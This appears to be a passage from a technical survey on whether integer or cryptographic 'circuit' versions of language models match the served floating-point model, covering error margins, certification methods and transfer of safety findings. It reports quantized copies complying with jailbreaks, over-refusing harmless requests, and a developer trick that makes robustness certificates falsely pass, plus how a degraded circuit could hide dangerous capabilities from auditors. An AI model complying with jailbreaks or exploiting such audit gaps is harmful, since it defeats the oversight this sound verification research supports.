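Numerical error changes a model's answer only if it exceeds the margin between the two highest scores, so the same error changes more answers in a model with smaller margins.

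Solberg measured the margin between the two best answers, and the error in that margin, on every seventh MMLU question. The error was similar in all three models, at 1.8 to 2.3 nats. The median margin was 8.3 nats in Qwen2.5-32B but only 5.6 in Qwen3-32B and 5.8 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An error of about 2 nats rarely changes the answer even when the margin is 5.6, so most changed answers come from questions with much smaller margins, which are more common in the less certain models.

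To test this explanation, Solberg took the rate at which the Qwen3 models changed their answers at each margin and applied it to the margins of Qwen2.5-32B. The difference in margins accounted for about 85% of the extra changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 60% of those in Qwen3-32B. These measurements predate the better division of precision between queries and keys, so the current error is probably smaller.

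An auditor could use margins to judge individual results. If the circuit function refuses a request with a margin of 10 nats at the decisive token, and its error is typically about 2 nats, the original very probably chooses the same token. If the margin is 0.5 nats, the refusal is weak evidence about the original. Even a 10-nat margin doesn't guarantee agreement, because the error on an unusual prompt could be much larger than the typical error.

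### A change of style with little change in accuracy

On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, such as "Okay, let's see", compared with 92 for the original. Its accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, so someone who saw only the score would not have known that a third of the answers had changed style.

The change in answering style accounts for most of the lost accuracy. Both models were correct less often when they answered step by step (89.2% for the integer model and 84.8% for the original) than when they answered directly (94.2% and 94.6%). If the integer model had used each style as often as the original did, with its accuracy in each style unchanged, it would have scored 93.9%, the same as the original. This assumes that the problems that trigger step-by-step answers are no harder than the others, which may not be true.

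Quantization without cryptography can also cause such a shift. The SmoothQuant version opened 324 answers in the step-by-step style, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the original's. The FP8 version shifted in the opposite direction, opening only 43 answers in that style. The first few tokens determine which style the model follows, so a small numerical error there can change hundreds of later tokens.

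The test conditions probably made the model unusually sensitive. Solberg prompted it with worked examples and without the chat format its developer intended, which may have made two answer styles about equally likely. Qwen3-30B-A3B never switched style under the same prompt. Solberg also raised the length limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens for the Qwen3 models, because the original limit would have cut off many step-by-step answers before the final number, and the score would mostly have counted changes of style.

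### Rare failures that averages hide

An average over encyclopedia text could look excellent even if the circuit function failed completely on one prompt in a million. Solberg searched directly for one kind of failure, in which an input has no valid proof because it pushes a value outside the range where the integer function is defined.

The search covered 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences meant to be difficult, including random tokens, random bytes, one token repeated 4,096 times, and repeated phrases of the kind used to override a model's instructions. None of these inputs pushed a value outside the permitted range in any of the three models. For the Qwen3 models, Solberg also tried each of the 151,936 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt. An earlier version of the circuit had failed on seven of these tokens in Qwen3-32B and two in Qwen3-30B-A3B, all of them rare,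 so Solberg added limits on the affected values.

This is better evidence than most systems have, but nobody optimized the difficult sequences against the circuit. Solberg notes that an adversary who knows the weights could do so. The test also checked only whether the circuit function was defined, so it would have missed a prompt on which the function returned a valid but very inaccurate result.

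### How disagreement grows with length

Greedy agreement is measured one token at a time, but a refusal or an answer usually takes many tokens. If the two models agree at each position independently with probability p, they produce the same n tokens with probability pⁿ.

| Comparison with the 16-bit model | Agreement per token | Same 20 tokens | Same 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of GPU (approximate) | 99.7% | 94% | 74% |
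| FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 40% | 1% |
| FlashProve, closer text set | 93.2% | 24% | 0.1% |
| FlashProve, other text set | 90.6% | 14% | 0.005% |
| Circuit function of Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 5% | below 0.0001% |

On these assumptions, the circuit function of Qwen2.5-32B would first differ from the original after about six tokens on average, and the FP8 version after about 21.

Real disagreements are not independent, and this can change the result considerably. Suppose the models always agree on half of all replies and agree at 72.6% of positions in the other half. The average agreement is still 86.3%, but the chance that all 20 tokens of a reply match is about 50%, because the first half always match and the others almost never do. If every reply instead has ten tokens on which the models always agree and ten on which they agree 72.6% of the time, the average is the same but the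 chance of a full match is about 4%.

The agreement rates also come from text that people wrote, and a model's own replies are probably easier to match. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the token to which it assigns the highest probability, which tends to produce predictable text. A standard refusal may have large margins at almost every position after the first few words, whereas encyclopedia articles are full of names and dates that a model cannot predict. The table therefore probably understates how often short, routine replies match, though none of these studies measured this.

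Researchers could find where the two models' greedy replies first differ without running the circuit function token by token. They would feed the original's reply to the circuit function once and find the first position where its top token differs. This works because both models receive the same preceding text up to the first difference, so their replies are identical exactly when they agree at every position of the original's reply. *DiFR* (2025) describes a similar procedure for checking commercial providers, in which a verifier requests greedy replies and replays them on a trusted implementation.

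A different reply may still reach the same answer. At the 82.4% agreement measured for Qwen3-32B, two independent 100-token solutions to a mathematics problem would practically never match word for word, but the integer model and the original were both right or both wrong on 93.6% of the GSM8K problems. A decision that depends on a single token, such as whether to begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", leaves less chance to recover from a changed word, and a matching score on mathematics problems is little evidence that the models make that decision alike.

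## When a mathematical guarantee carries over to the floating-point model

A mathematical guarantee covers every input in a stated set, while benchmarks and agreement rates describe only a sample. The best-studied guarantee is local robustness, which means that changing a given input by less than some radius r never changes the model's top-scoring output. For an image classifier, it might mean that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% never changes the label of a particular stop-sign image. A proof of local robustness for the circuit function applies to the original model only if someone can also bound the difference between the two models' scores.

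### The margin condition

Suppose that, for some input, every score of the original model is within ε of the circuit function's score for the same option. If the circuit function's highest score exceeds its second highest by more than 2ε, both models choose the same option.

The proof is short. Let a be the circuit function's top choice and b any other option, and write C for the circuit function's scores and M for the original model's. Then

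M(a) ≥ C(a) − ε > C(b) + ε ≥ M(b)

The outer inequalities hold because no score differs by more than ε, and the middle one holds because C(a) − C(b) exceeds 2ε.

If ε = 0.5 and the circuit function scores "refuse" at 3.0 and "comply" at 1.8, the original model must score "refuse" at 2.5 or more and "comply" at 2.3 or less, so it also refuses. If the circuit function had scored "comply" at 2.1, the original could score "refuse" at 2.5 and "comply" at 2.6, so it might comply. The condition is symmetric between the two models, so the margin can be measured on either one.

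A guarantee for a whole set of inputs carries over only if both requirements hold at every input in the set. A robustness certificate must show that the margin stays above 2ε, whereas an ordinary one shows only that it stays above zero. ε must also account for input rounding, because the circuit accepts only fixed-point numbers.

A developer who cares about a single prompt can run both models and compare the results. A worst-case error bound ε becomes necessary when the set of prompts is too large to test. Bounding the error in the margin directly is often better, because errors that shift all scores equally leave the choice unchanged. If the margin differs by at most η between the models, a margin above η is enough to guarantee that they make the same choice, and η is never more than 2ε.

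### Computing a worst-case error

Interval analysis bounds each value in a network by working forward from the input ranges, one operation at a time, and assuming the worst case at each step. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the resulting ranges contain every possible value of a node, which checking sample points cannot ensure.

A small network from Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, illustrates the method:

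f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.45 and 0.55. The first ReLU then returns between 0 and 0.25 and the second between 2.5 and 3.0, so interval analysis gives an output between 2.5 and 3.25. The true range is 2.55 to 3.0. The computed range is too wide because the first ReLU reaches 0.25 only if x₂ is 0.45, while the second reaches 3.0 only if x₂ is 0.55. Interval analysis treats the two ReLU ranges as independent even though both depend on x₂, and it loses more information of this kind at every layer.

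More complex methods keep some of that information. A zonotope describes each value as a center plus multiples of shared variables, so opposite effects of the same input can cancel. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes one verifier that attaches a zonotope to every neuron, together with plain lower and upper bounds.

Analyzing two networks separately and subtracting the results gives a larger ε than necessary. Two identical copies of the small network would appear to differ by up to 0.75. Differential verification instead tracks the difference through both networks. If the weights are equal and each input differs by at most 1/64, each of the two sums differs by at most 5/64. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 10/64, or about 0.16.

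Sena and colleagues require the output to be at least 2.7 for the inputs 0.749 and 0.498. The output is 2.745 with real numbers but only about 2.69 with six fractional bits, which is below the requirement. For a threshold on a single score, the slack has to exceed ε, but here the slack was 0.045 and the possible error was 0.16. The failure occurs when both inputs are rounded down to multiples of 1/64. Rounding them to the nearest multiple gives 2.75, which meets the requirement.

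In deep networks the bound usually grows far beyond any realistic margin, because worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers can magnify earlier errors by a factor of 1.5 and adds a new error of 0.001, the bound is about 383. A guarantee would then require a margin of 767, but the median margins Solberg measured were 5.6 to 8.3 nats. Residual connections do not prevent this growth, since a layer h + f(h) in which f scales errors by up to 0.5 still has a worst-case factor of 1.5.

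### Bounds that work for small networks

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) constructs circuits with a proven error bound for small classifiers under homomorphic encryption. Working layer by layer, the method computes a range guaranteed to contain the inputs to each activation function, fits a polynomial to the function on that range, and allows for the polynomial's largest error when computing the next range. It then uses zonotopes to bound the difference between the outputs of the polynomial network and the original. Adding a bound on the encryption noise gives an error bound ε for the whole circuit.

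The same study provides direct evidence that ranges estimated from samples are unsafe. With ranges taken from one collection of handwritten digits, 5.2% of the unmanipulated images in another collection fell outside them. For the larger of two classifiers of everyday images, small rotations and added noise pushed 46.7% of the images outside. Kern and colleagues confirmed on a subset of the digits that such inputs corrupt the encrypted result. Their certified circuits had no such failures. Certification reduced the larger image classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 75.1% and barely changed that of the three other networks. However, their bound is relative to a network that computes with real numbers, so it leaves out the rounding in the floating-point original.

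*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents CoMPAQt, an algorithm that does not need ε. It computes an upper limit on the quantized network's confidence over all inputs that this network classifies differently from its original. Any answer with a higher confidence must therefore match the original's. If confidence is measured by the margin, the exact limit cannot exceed 2ε, and it may be much lower because the largest errors need not occur where the two networks disagree.

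CoMPAQt searches for this limit with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The search is difficult because an ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces, while an 8-bit version is a staircase with 256. CoMPAQt encloses the staircase in a slanted band and links matching neurons in the two networks to narrow the search. When the quantized network's confidence is too low, the system repeats the computation at higher precision. In tests on handwritten digits, tabular data and aircraft collision avoidance, this guaranteed the same classification as the original network for every possible input and used 3.8 times less computation on average.

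The quantized networks in that study still add products and biases without rounding to integers, so a cryptographic circuit would need further analysis. Computing the limit also requires the weights of both networks, so an auditor who cannot see them would have to trust the developer's result or demand a proof of the computation.

### Robustness proofs with hidden weights

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces PANDA, a system that uses zero-knowledge techniques to prove local robustness. The developer and the auditor agree on an input, a radius and a limit u. The developer then proves that, for every input within that radius of the agreed one, a wrong class's score minus the right class's score is at most u. Ordinary robustness corresponds to u = 0. If ε were known, setting u slightly below −2ε would satisfy the margin condition.

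PANDA builds on CROWN, an established method for verifying networks. CROWN places one straight line above each activation function and another below it, over the range of the function's possible inputs. It substitutes these lines for the curves and works backward from the output to the input. This gives upper and lower linear bounds on the output, and their extremes over the permitted inputs are easy to calculate.

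The developer runs a fixed-point version of CROWN outside the proof, commits to the weights and all intermediate bounds, and proves each step correct. For S-shaped functions such as tanh, checking four points is enough to show that a line stays on the correct side of the curve over the whole interval: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve is as steep as the line. For networks with 2.9 million parameters, proving took less than six minutes and verification less than 15 seconds. The test program omits the zero-knowledge protection, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only a small constant factor to the proving time.

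Zhong and colleagues' proof shows that the fixed-point bounds satisfy the encoded constraints. They acknowledge that they have not shown that this implies robustness, even for the quantized network, and that they cannot guarantee what result CROWN would give with real or floating-point numbers.

The implication can fail because PANDA rounds down whenever it rescales a number. At scale 256, an upper bound of 0.3 becomes 76/256, or 0.297, which is not a valid upper bound if the true value can reach 0.3. A sound method has to round upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

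Zhong and colleagues measured the effect by comparing PANDA's output bounds with CROWN's, and called the difference drift. With 14-bit numbers, drift was at most 0.3% for the ReLU networks in their main comparison. For tanh networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, it rose from 1.8% with three layers to 6.3% with four. The only model tested with 8-bit numbers had a drift of −12.6%. PANDA accepted every claim in the experiment, so no certificates were lost to rounding. But CROWN had already certified all of those claims, so the experiment could not have revealed a false claim that PANDA would accept.

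*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which runs CROWN under secure two-party computation. This also lets the auditor hide the test input. SecureCROWN's results strictly match those of CROWN run without encryption, so they depend on CROWN's assumption that the network computes with real numbers.

Azkaban, a system by Das, Ng and colleagues, addresses the rounding problem that affects PANDA. According to Zhong and colleagues, it proves the steps of DeepZono, a zonotope method, and uses fixed-point interval analysis to ensure that quantization cannot make a certificate invalid. PANDA is faster and its proofs are much smaller. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's analysis to give PANDA a provable guarantee, but they do not say whether Azkaban's guarantee extends to a floating-point program.

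### Real-number certificates and floating-point programs

A sound proof about a real-number network does not by itself prove anything about the floating-point program, and most verifiers ignore the difference between their scores. If the circuit's scores are within ε₁ of the real-number network's, and the program's scores are within ε₂ of the real-number network's, then the circuit's and the program's scores differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂.

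Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that verifiers that ignore floating-point rounding can produce false certificates, even when their real-number reasoning is exact. They searched for inputs whose distance from a change of class is almost exactly the certified distance, where a tiny rounding error is enough to change the result.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether more cautious verifiers have the same weakness. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most L·r, so a margin above L·r certifies the radius r. Verifiers overestimate L, but the excess did not always absorb the rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for three FP32 networks, though only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search of the test images found none.

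A dishonest developer can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the combined effect in the next layer. With real numbers, the two changes almost exactly cancel. FP32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 0.3 becomes 0.3125 after the addition and subtraction, and the sums in the next layer add larger errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were demonstrably false. For a similarly altered classifier of everyday images, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

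This attack matters for cryptographic audits because the auditor cannot inspect the weights. An integer circuit with enough bits would add and subtract the constant exactly, so it could receive a valid certificate even though the floating-point program with the same weights misbehaves.

Murray's remedy is to include the rounding errors in the condition:

margin − L·r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the tested input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within the radius. Murray computes both layer by layer and rules out overflow with a separate check. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for four FP32 networks. The last column uses tighter bounds, which Murray obtained by also running each network in 64-bit floating point and measuring the difference.

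| Network | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, so size does not explain why the first lost about 1 percentage point and the second 27. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector, and CIFAR-10's inputs are much larger relative to the certified radius. The method also matters. Murray also tested GPUPoly, which follows bounds through individual neurons. GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of five image models once the analysis included FP32 rounding, even though the comparison favored it by undercounting that rounding.

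Verifying the program code itself would leave the smallest gap. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of an error that real-number analysis would miss. The function x/(|x| + 1) should never decrease as x grows, but in FP32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a value slightly above 15. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs with known answers. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. The largest network had only 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

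### Language models

None of these methods currently provides a useful worst-case guarantee for a large language model. Computing time is one obstacle. PANDA's proving time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. Going from four layers of 1,024 neurons to 48 layers of 5,120 would multiply that time by about 18,000, from roughly five minutes to two months, not counting attention.

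Loose bounds are a more serious obstacle. Murray cites work that extends real-number Lipschitz certificates to models with billions of parameters, but the floating-point version covers only dense ReLU networks, without attention or residual connections. The floating-point version is also useful only if each layer's width times the relative rounding error is far below 1. For BF16 and a width of 4,096, that product is 16. With 16-bit floating point, Murray's method certified nothing, even for the small networks. Graphics processors often add up 16-bit products in FP32, which makes the true error much smaller, but Murray leaves this to future work.

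A suitable set of inputs is also harder to define for text than for images, because paraphrases of a dangerous request do not form a neat region around it the way slightly altered images surround an original. Zhong and colleagues' tests included two small text classifiers. CROWN certified 54 of 100 claims for the one that rates the risk of medical queries, but only 3 of 100 for the other, which distinguishes people from robots. A small classifier that screens a language model's prompts is therefore a more realistic candidate for certification than the model itself, though its certificate would not cover the model's replies. Guaranteeing a 100-token refusal under greedy decoding would require the margin to exceed 2ε at all 100 positions for every prompt in the set.

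## Whether behavioral safety findings carry over

Nobody can yet prove that the integer and floating-point versions of a large language model make the same choice on every prompt. An auditor who tests the circuit function therefore needs another argument for applying the results to the served model. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On a set of test prompts, the circuit function showed some behavior, such as complying with harmful requests, at rate p.
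2. The served model's outputs are close to the circuit function's under some measure d.
3. Two models that are close under d show the behavior at nearly the same rate.
4. Therefore, the served model shows the behavior at about rate p.

A cryptographic proof can establish that the circuit function gave particular replies, but the rate p also depends on who labels them. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, labeled a sample of replies by hand without knowing which version of the model had written each one. For one small chat model, the estimated share of harmful replies was 38.3% based on these labels and 21.1% based on a judge model's. Much of the difference came from replies that a length limit cut off just after the model began to comply. An auditor can compare the rates of two models only if the judge, the prompts and the sampling settings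 are the same for both.

For safety findings to carry over, the circuit function must also stay close to the original on the prompts that safety tests use, which are harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The published comparisons use encyclopedia and web text, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. A jailbreak that almost works leaves the model about equally likely to refuse or comply, so a small numerical error is more likely to change the outcome than it would be on an encyclopedia article.

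### What closeness can guarantee

If d is the total variation distance, the third premise is a theorem. For a given prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the served model gives the complete reply y, and Q(y) the probability that the circuit function gives it. Then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The probability of any behavior that someone can recognize from the reply differs between the two models by at most this amount. Suppose the served model refuses with probability 0.90, complies with probability 0.06 and changes the subject with probability 0.04, and the circuit function's probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The distance is half of 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05. Compliance differs by 4 percentage points and refusal by 5, and no other behavior based on these replies can differ by more than 5. Over a set of prompts, the rate of a behavior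 changes by at most the average distance.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible 500-token replies, but researchers can measure the KL divergence one token at a time. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two distributions over whole replies is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with the preceding text drawn from the served model. Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a limit on the distance:

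TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

At a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token reply has a total divergence of 0.5 nats, so the distance is at most √0.25, or 0.5. The rate of a behavior could therefore change by up to 50 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues measured 0.003 to 0.015 nats per token for their 16-bit versions of the larger models. Over 500 tokens, the lower figure allows a change of up to 87 points, and the higher one allows any change. To guarantee a change of at most 1 point, the divergence would have to average no more than 0.0000004 nats per token.

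The bound is weak because it covers every conceivable behavior, including the worst case in which all of the divergence pushes a single behavior in one direction. A large bound is therefore not evidence of a large change. Under greedy decoding, Kaya's 8-bit copies of three chat models worded their replies differently from the originals on 92%, 65% and 93% of prompts. Because greedy decoding gives each model only one reply per prompt, the average distance equals the share of prompts on which the replies differ, so the bound allowed changes of up to 92, 65 and 93 percentage points. The rates of harmful replies changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

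A tighter bound is possible for behaviors determined early in a reply. If the first five tokens determine whether the model refuses, only the divergence at those tokens counts, and 0.001 nats per token can change the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points. Kaya cites earlier research showing that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens. But the divergence at those tokens may be well above average, and some replies in Kaya's tests opened like refusals and then began to comply.

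Because the general bound provides so little information, the auditor has to test directly how rounding affects safety behavior. The experiments described next all concern ordinary quantization, not cryptographic circuits.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In the first test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which they had to continue. According to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 33). In the second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B did not shift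 significantly in the first test, Qwen2.5-3B did not in the second, and Qwen3-4B did not in either.

Llama's 4-bit copy complied less often but was no better at recognizing harm, since it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. Across six such versions of each model, the average shift was close to zero, although individual versions of Llama moved by as much as 7 points in one direction or the other. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift in both models, though neither reversed version differed significantly from the original on its own. Scaling the error up or down changed the behavior roughly in proportion. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors in each copy.

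The experiment with half the rounding error is the most relevant to circuit functions. That version of Llama complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often, but the log probability it gave to the original's harmless replies fell by only 0.005 nats per token. This drop is about as small as the divergences that Yoon and colleagues measured for their 16-bit versions. The drop and the divergences are slightly different quantities, measured on different texts, but the result shows that a very small average difference can accompany a noticeable shift in refusals.

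*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports larger losses. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, with six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar looked for copies whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while their text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original's. Nine copies met these criteria and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round. The most extreme were two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rates fell by 62 and 68 points while their scores for similarity to reference answers rose by 8 points. For Mistral-7B, the drops were 16 and 12 points. But in llama.cpp formats with roughly 4 to 8 bits, refusal rates, as labeled by a judge model, never changed by more than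 3 points.

The quantization method's name and the number of bits do not predict how safety behavior will change. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original did. The two studies used different prompts and conversion software, so both findings can be right. Kadadekar also paired each measure of quality with each measure of safety. In all 36 pairings, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

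The most careful evidence that compression can leave safety nearly unchanged comes from human ratings. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated replies to 1,067 difficult safety questions. They judged 90.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies safe at 16 bits and 90.8% safe after 4-bit compression with a method called QUIK. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 7.8%. A 2-bit copy made with another method did much worse, with 78.8% safe replies and 13.5% unsafe ones.

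QUIK preserved safety better than AWQ on Llama but worse on Mistral-7B. On the same questions, with a judge model in place of the linguists, QUIK cut Mistral's share of safe replies from 84.8% to 76.4%, while AWQ cut it by less than 2 percentage points. AWQ cut Llama's share by nearly 4 points.

These results suggest that light compression usually leaves refusals almost unchanged, but that at 4 bits the effect varies from copy to copy. A circuit is also a copy with its own pattern of errors, so two circuits derived from the same checkpoint with different scales or lookup tables could shift refusals in opposite directions. A safety test of one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

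### Bias and truthfulness

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that short safety tests missed a compressed model's stereotypes. Ferrara tested Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits and in compressed copies averaging about 5.2, 2.8 and 1.1 bits per weight. All four versions refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and gave the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Ferrara then gave the compressed copies open-ended requests in eight languages. In one example from Ferrara's article about the study, a landlord mentions that some of the tenants who are behind on rent are students and others are middle-aged. A judge model from a different developer found stereotypes in 23.8% of the answers at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits.

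The study did not run this open-ended test on the 16-bit model, so it cannot show that compression caused the stereotypes; the original may produce them just as often.

Ferrara also warns that it is uncertain whether stereotyping rises with compression. The independent judge model's rates were roughly flat, while those from a smaller judge in the same family as the model under test were far lower but rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. On a second open-ended benchmark, both judges' rates rose as precision fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, with the independent judge's going from 13.5% to 23.0%. In five other model families, the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit copies were all within statistical noise.

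Ferrara suggests that results differ between short and open-ended tests because safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests, which gives those refusals wide margins, whereas avoiding a stereotype in a free-form answer has a narrow margin, so a small error can change the answer. This is plausible and fits Solberg's finding that errors mostly change answers with small margins, but Ferrara acknowledges that three data points can't confirm it. Ferrara also treats rounding as random noise that averages to zero across prompts, but Kaya's results suggest that the noise in a particular copy can push refusals consistently in one direction.

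An auditor risks relying on a test that gives very different models the same score. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been deliberately altered to remove its tendency to refuse. It scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original, but only 63.3% of its replies to the open-ended questions were safe, compared with 93.1% for the original. Equal scores on a multiple-choice test are therefore little evidence that a circuit function and a served model refuse the same requests.

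Equal scores can also hide changes that cancel out. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized copies of ten models on 13 sets of questions about bias. Only 11.4% of the overall scores changed significantly, and they were about as likely to improve as to worsen. Even where the overall score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Within a single model, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. The 4-bit copies changed four to six times as many answers as the 8-bit copies, and larger models were not consistently more stable.

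Whether quantization increases or reduces harmful behavior can also depend on the kind of harm. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization increased stereotyping and unfair treatment but reduced toxic language.

Most changes in truthfulness at 4 bits are small. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to label statements as true or false. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-70B scored 98.0% at 16 bits and 97.6% at 4 bits. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful replies fell by about 3 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and by less than 1 percentage point for Llama-3.1-8B.

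The exceptions again depended on which copy was tested. On statements of the form "both A and B", the original Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.8%, its AWQ copy 73.7%, and its GPTQ copy 93.4%. On negated statements, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.2%, while two 2-bit copies scored 92.0% and 49.4%.

### Single replies, average rates and rare failures

A single harmful reply from the circuit function proves that the committed weights can produce it under one set of rounding rules. The auditor can often send the same prompt to the served model. If the harmful reply appears there too, the auditor doesn't need to show that the circuit function and the served model are close.

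A single refusal by the original model is weaker evidence of how the served model will respond. In Kaya's tests, even the 8-bit copies changed the judged label on 3 to 10% of prompts, so the served model might comply with that request unless the original refused by a large margin.

Average rates carry over better than individual labels because most label changes cancel out. The change in a rate cannot exceed the share of prompts whose label changed, and it is usually far smaller. But Kaya's 4-bit results show that cancellation is not guaranteed, so it is safer to measure the change by giving both models the same prompts. If 10% of the labels change, 400 prompts are enough to estimate the change in the rate to within about 3 percentage points, and about 3,800 are enough for 1 point.

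Findings about rare failures are the hardest to transfer. If the circuit function gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, the served model could give one as often as 11 times in 10,000, even with a total variation distance of only 0.001, which is far smaller than anyone could guarantee today. A useful guarantee would have to limit the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but per-token ratios multiply over the length of a reply. Even if the served model never gives a token more than 1.01 times the probability that the circuit function gives it, a particular 500-token reply could be 145 times as likely. Where the circuit's sampler excludes very unlikely tokens, as Solberg's does, the ratio has no limit.

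Testing more prompts reduces uncertainty only about the model tested. If 3,000 random samples from the circuit function contain no dangerous reply, the auditor can be 95% confident that the circuit function's rate of dangerous replies on such prompts is below 0.1%, but the served model's rate could be higher.

### When a degraded circuit hides a capability

Some safety decisions depend on whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. A circuit function that represents the model poorly may fail at a task that the original can do. In the extreme case, Yoon and colleagues' coarse normalization tables raised perplexity more than a thousandfold. A circuit with those tables would fail every test of dangerous capabilities and never give usable instructions for anything, so it would look perfectly safe.

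Small losses can also matter when a task has many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, but one that does so 98.5% of the time succeeds in only 22%. The small losses that Solberg measured on a general-knowledge test are therefore a poor guide to how much the circuit functions would lose on long tasks.

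If the circuit function reliably completes a dangerous task, the original very probably can too, because rounding seldom adds a skill. Failure is weaker evidence, because the conversion may have removed some of the original's ability, and the auditor needs to know how much. The auditor could estimate the loss by giving both models the same harmless tests in related skills, such as ordinary programming, and then lower the danger threshold by the difference in scores. This assumes that rounding damages dangerous and harmless skills equally, which nobody appears to have checked.

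A copy that refuses more often, like Kaya's 4-bit Llama, will look less capable on any test that counts refusals as failures.

No known published study compares dangerous capabilities before and after quantization. Tests of general ability give only indirect evidence. On a general-knowledge test, the original Qwen3.6-27B scored 94.7%, while Ferrara's quantized copies scored 93.4% at 2.8 bits and 87.7% at 1.1 bits. Substantial compression can evidently leave most of a model's knowledge intact.

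### Readings of internal activations

Auditors may also want to examine the model's internals, for example to check whether it represents a request as dangerous. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. A probe trained on the original model may need to be adapted to work on the circuit function. For instance, Solberg's circuit rotates the activations, so the probe has to be rotated in the same way.

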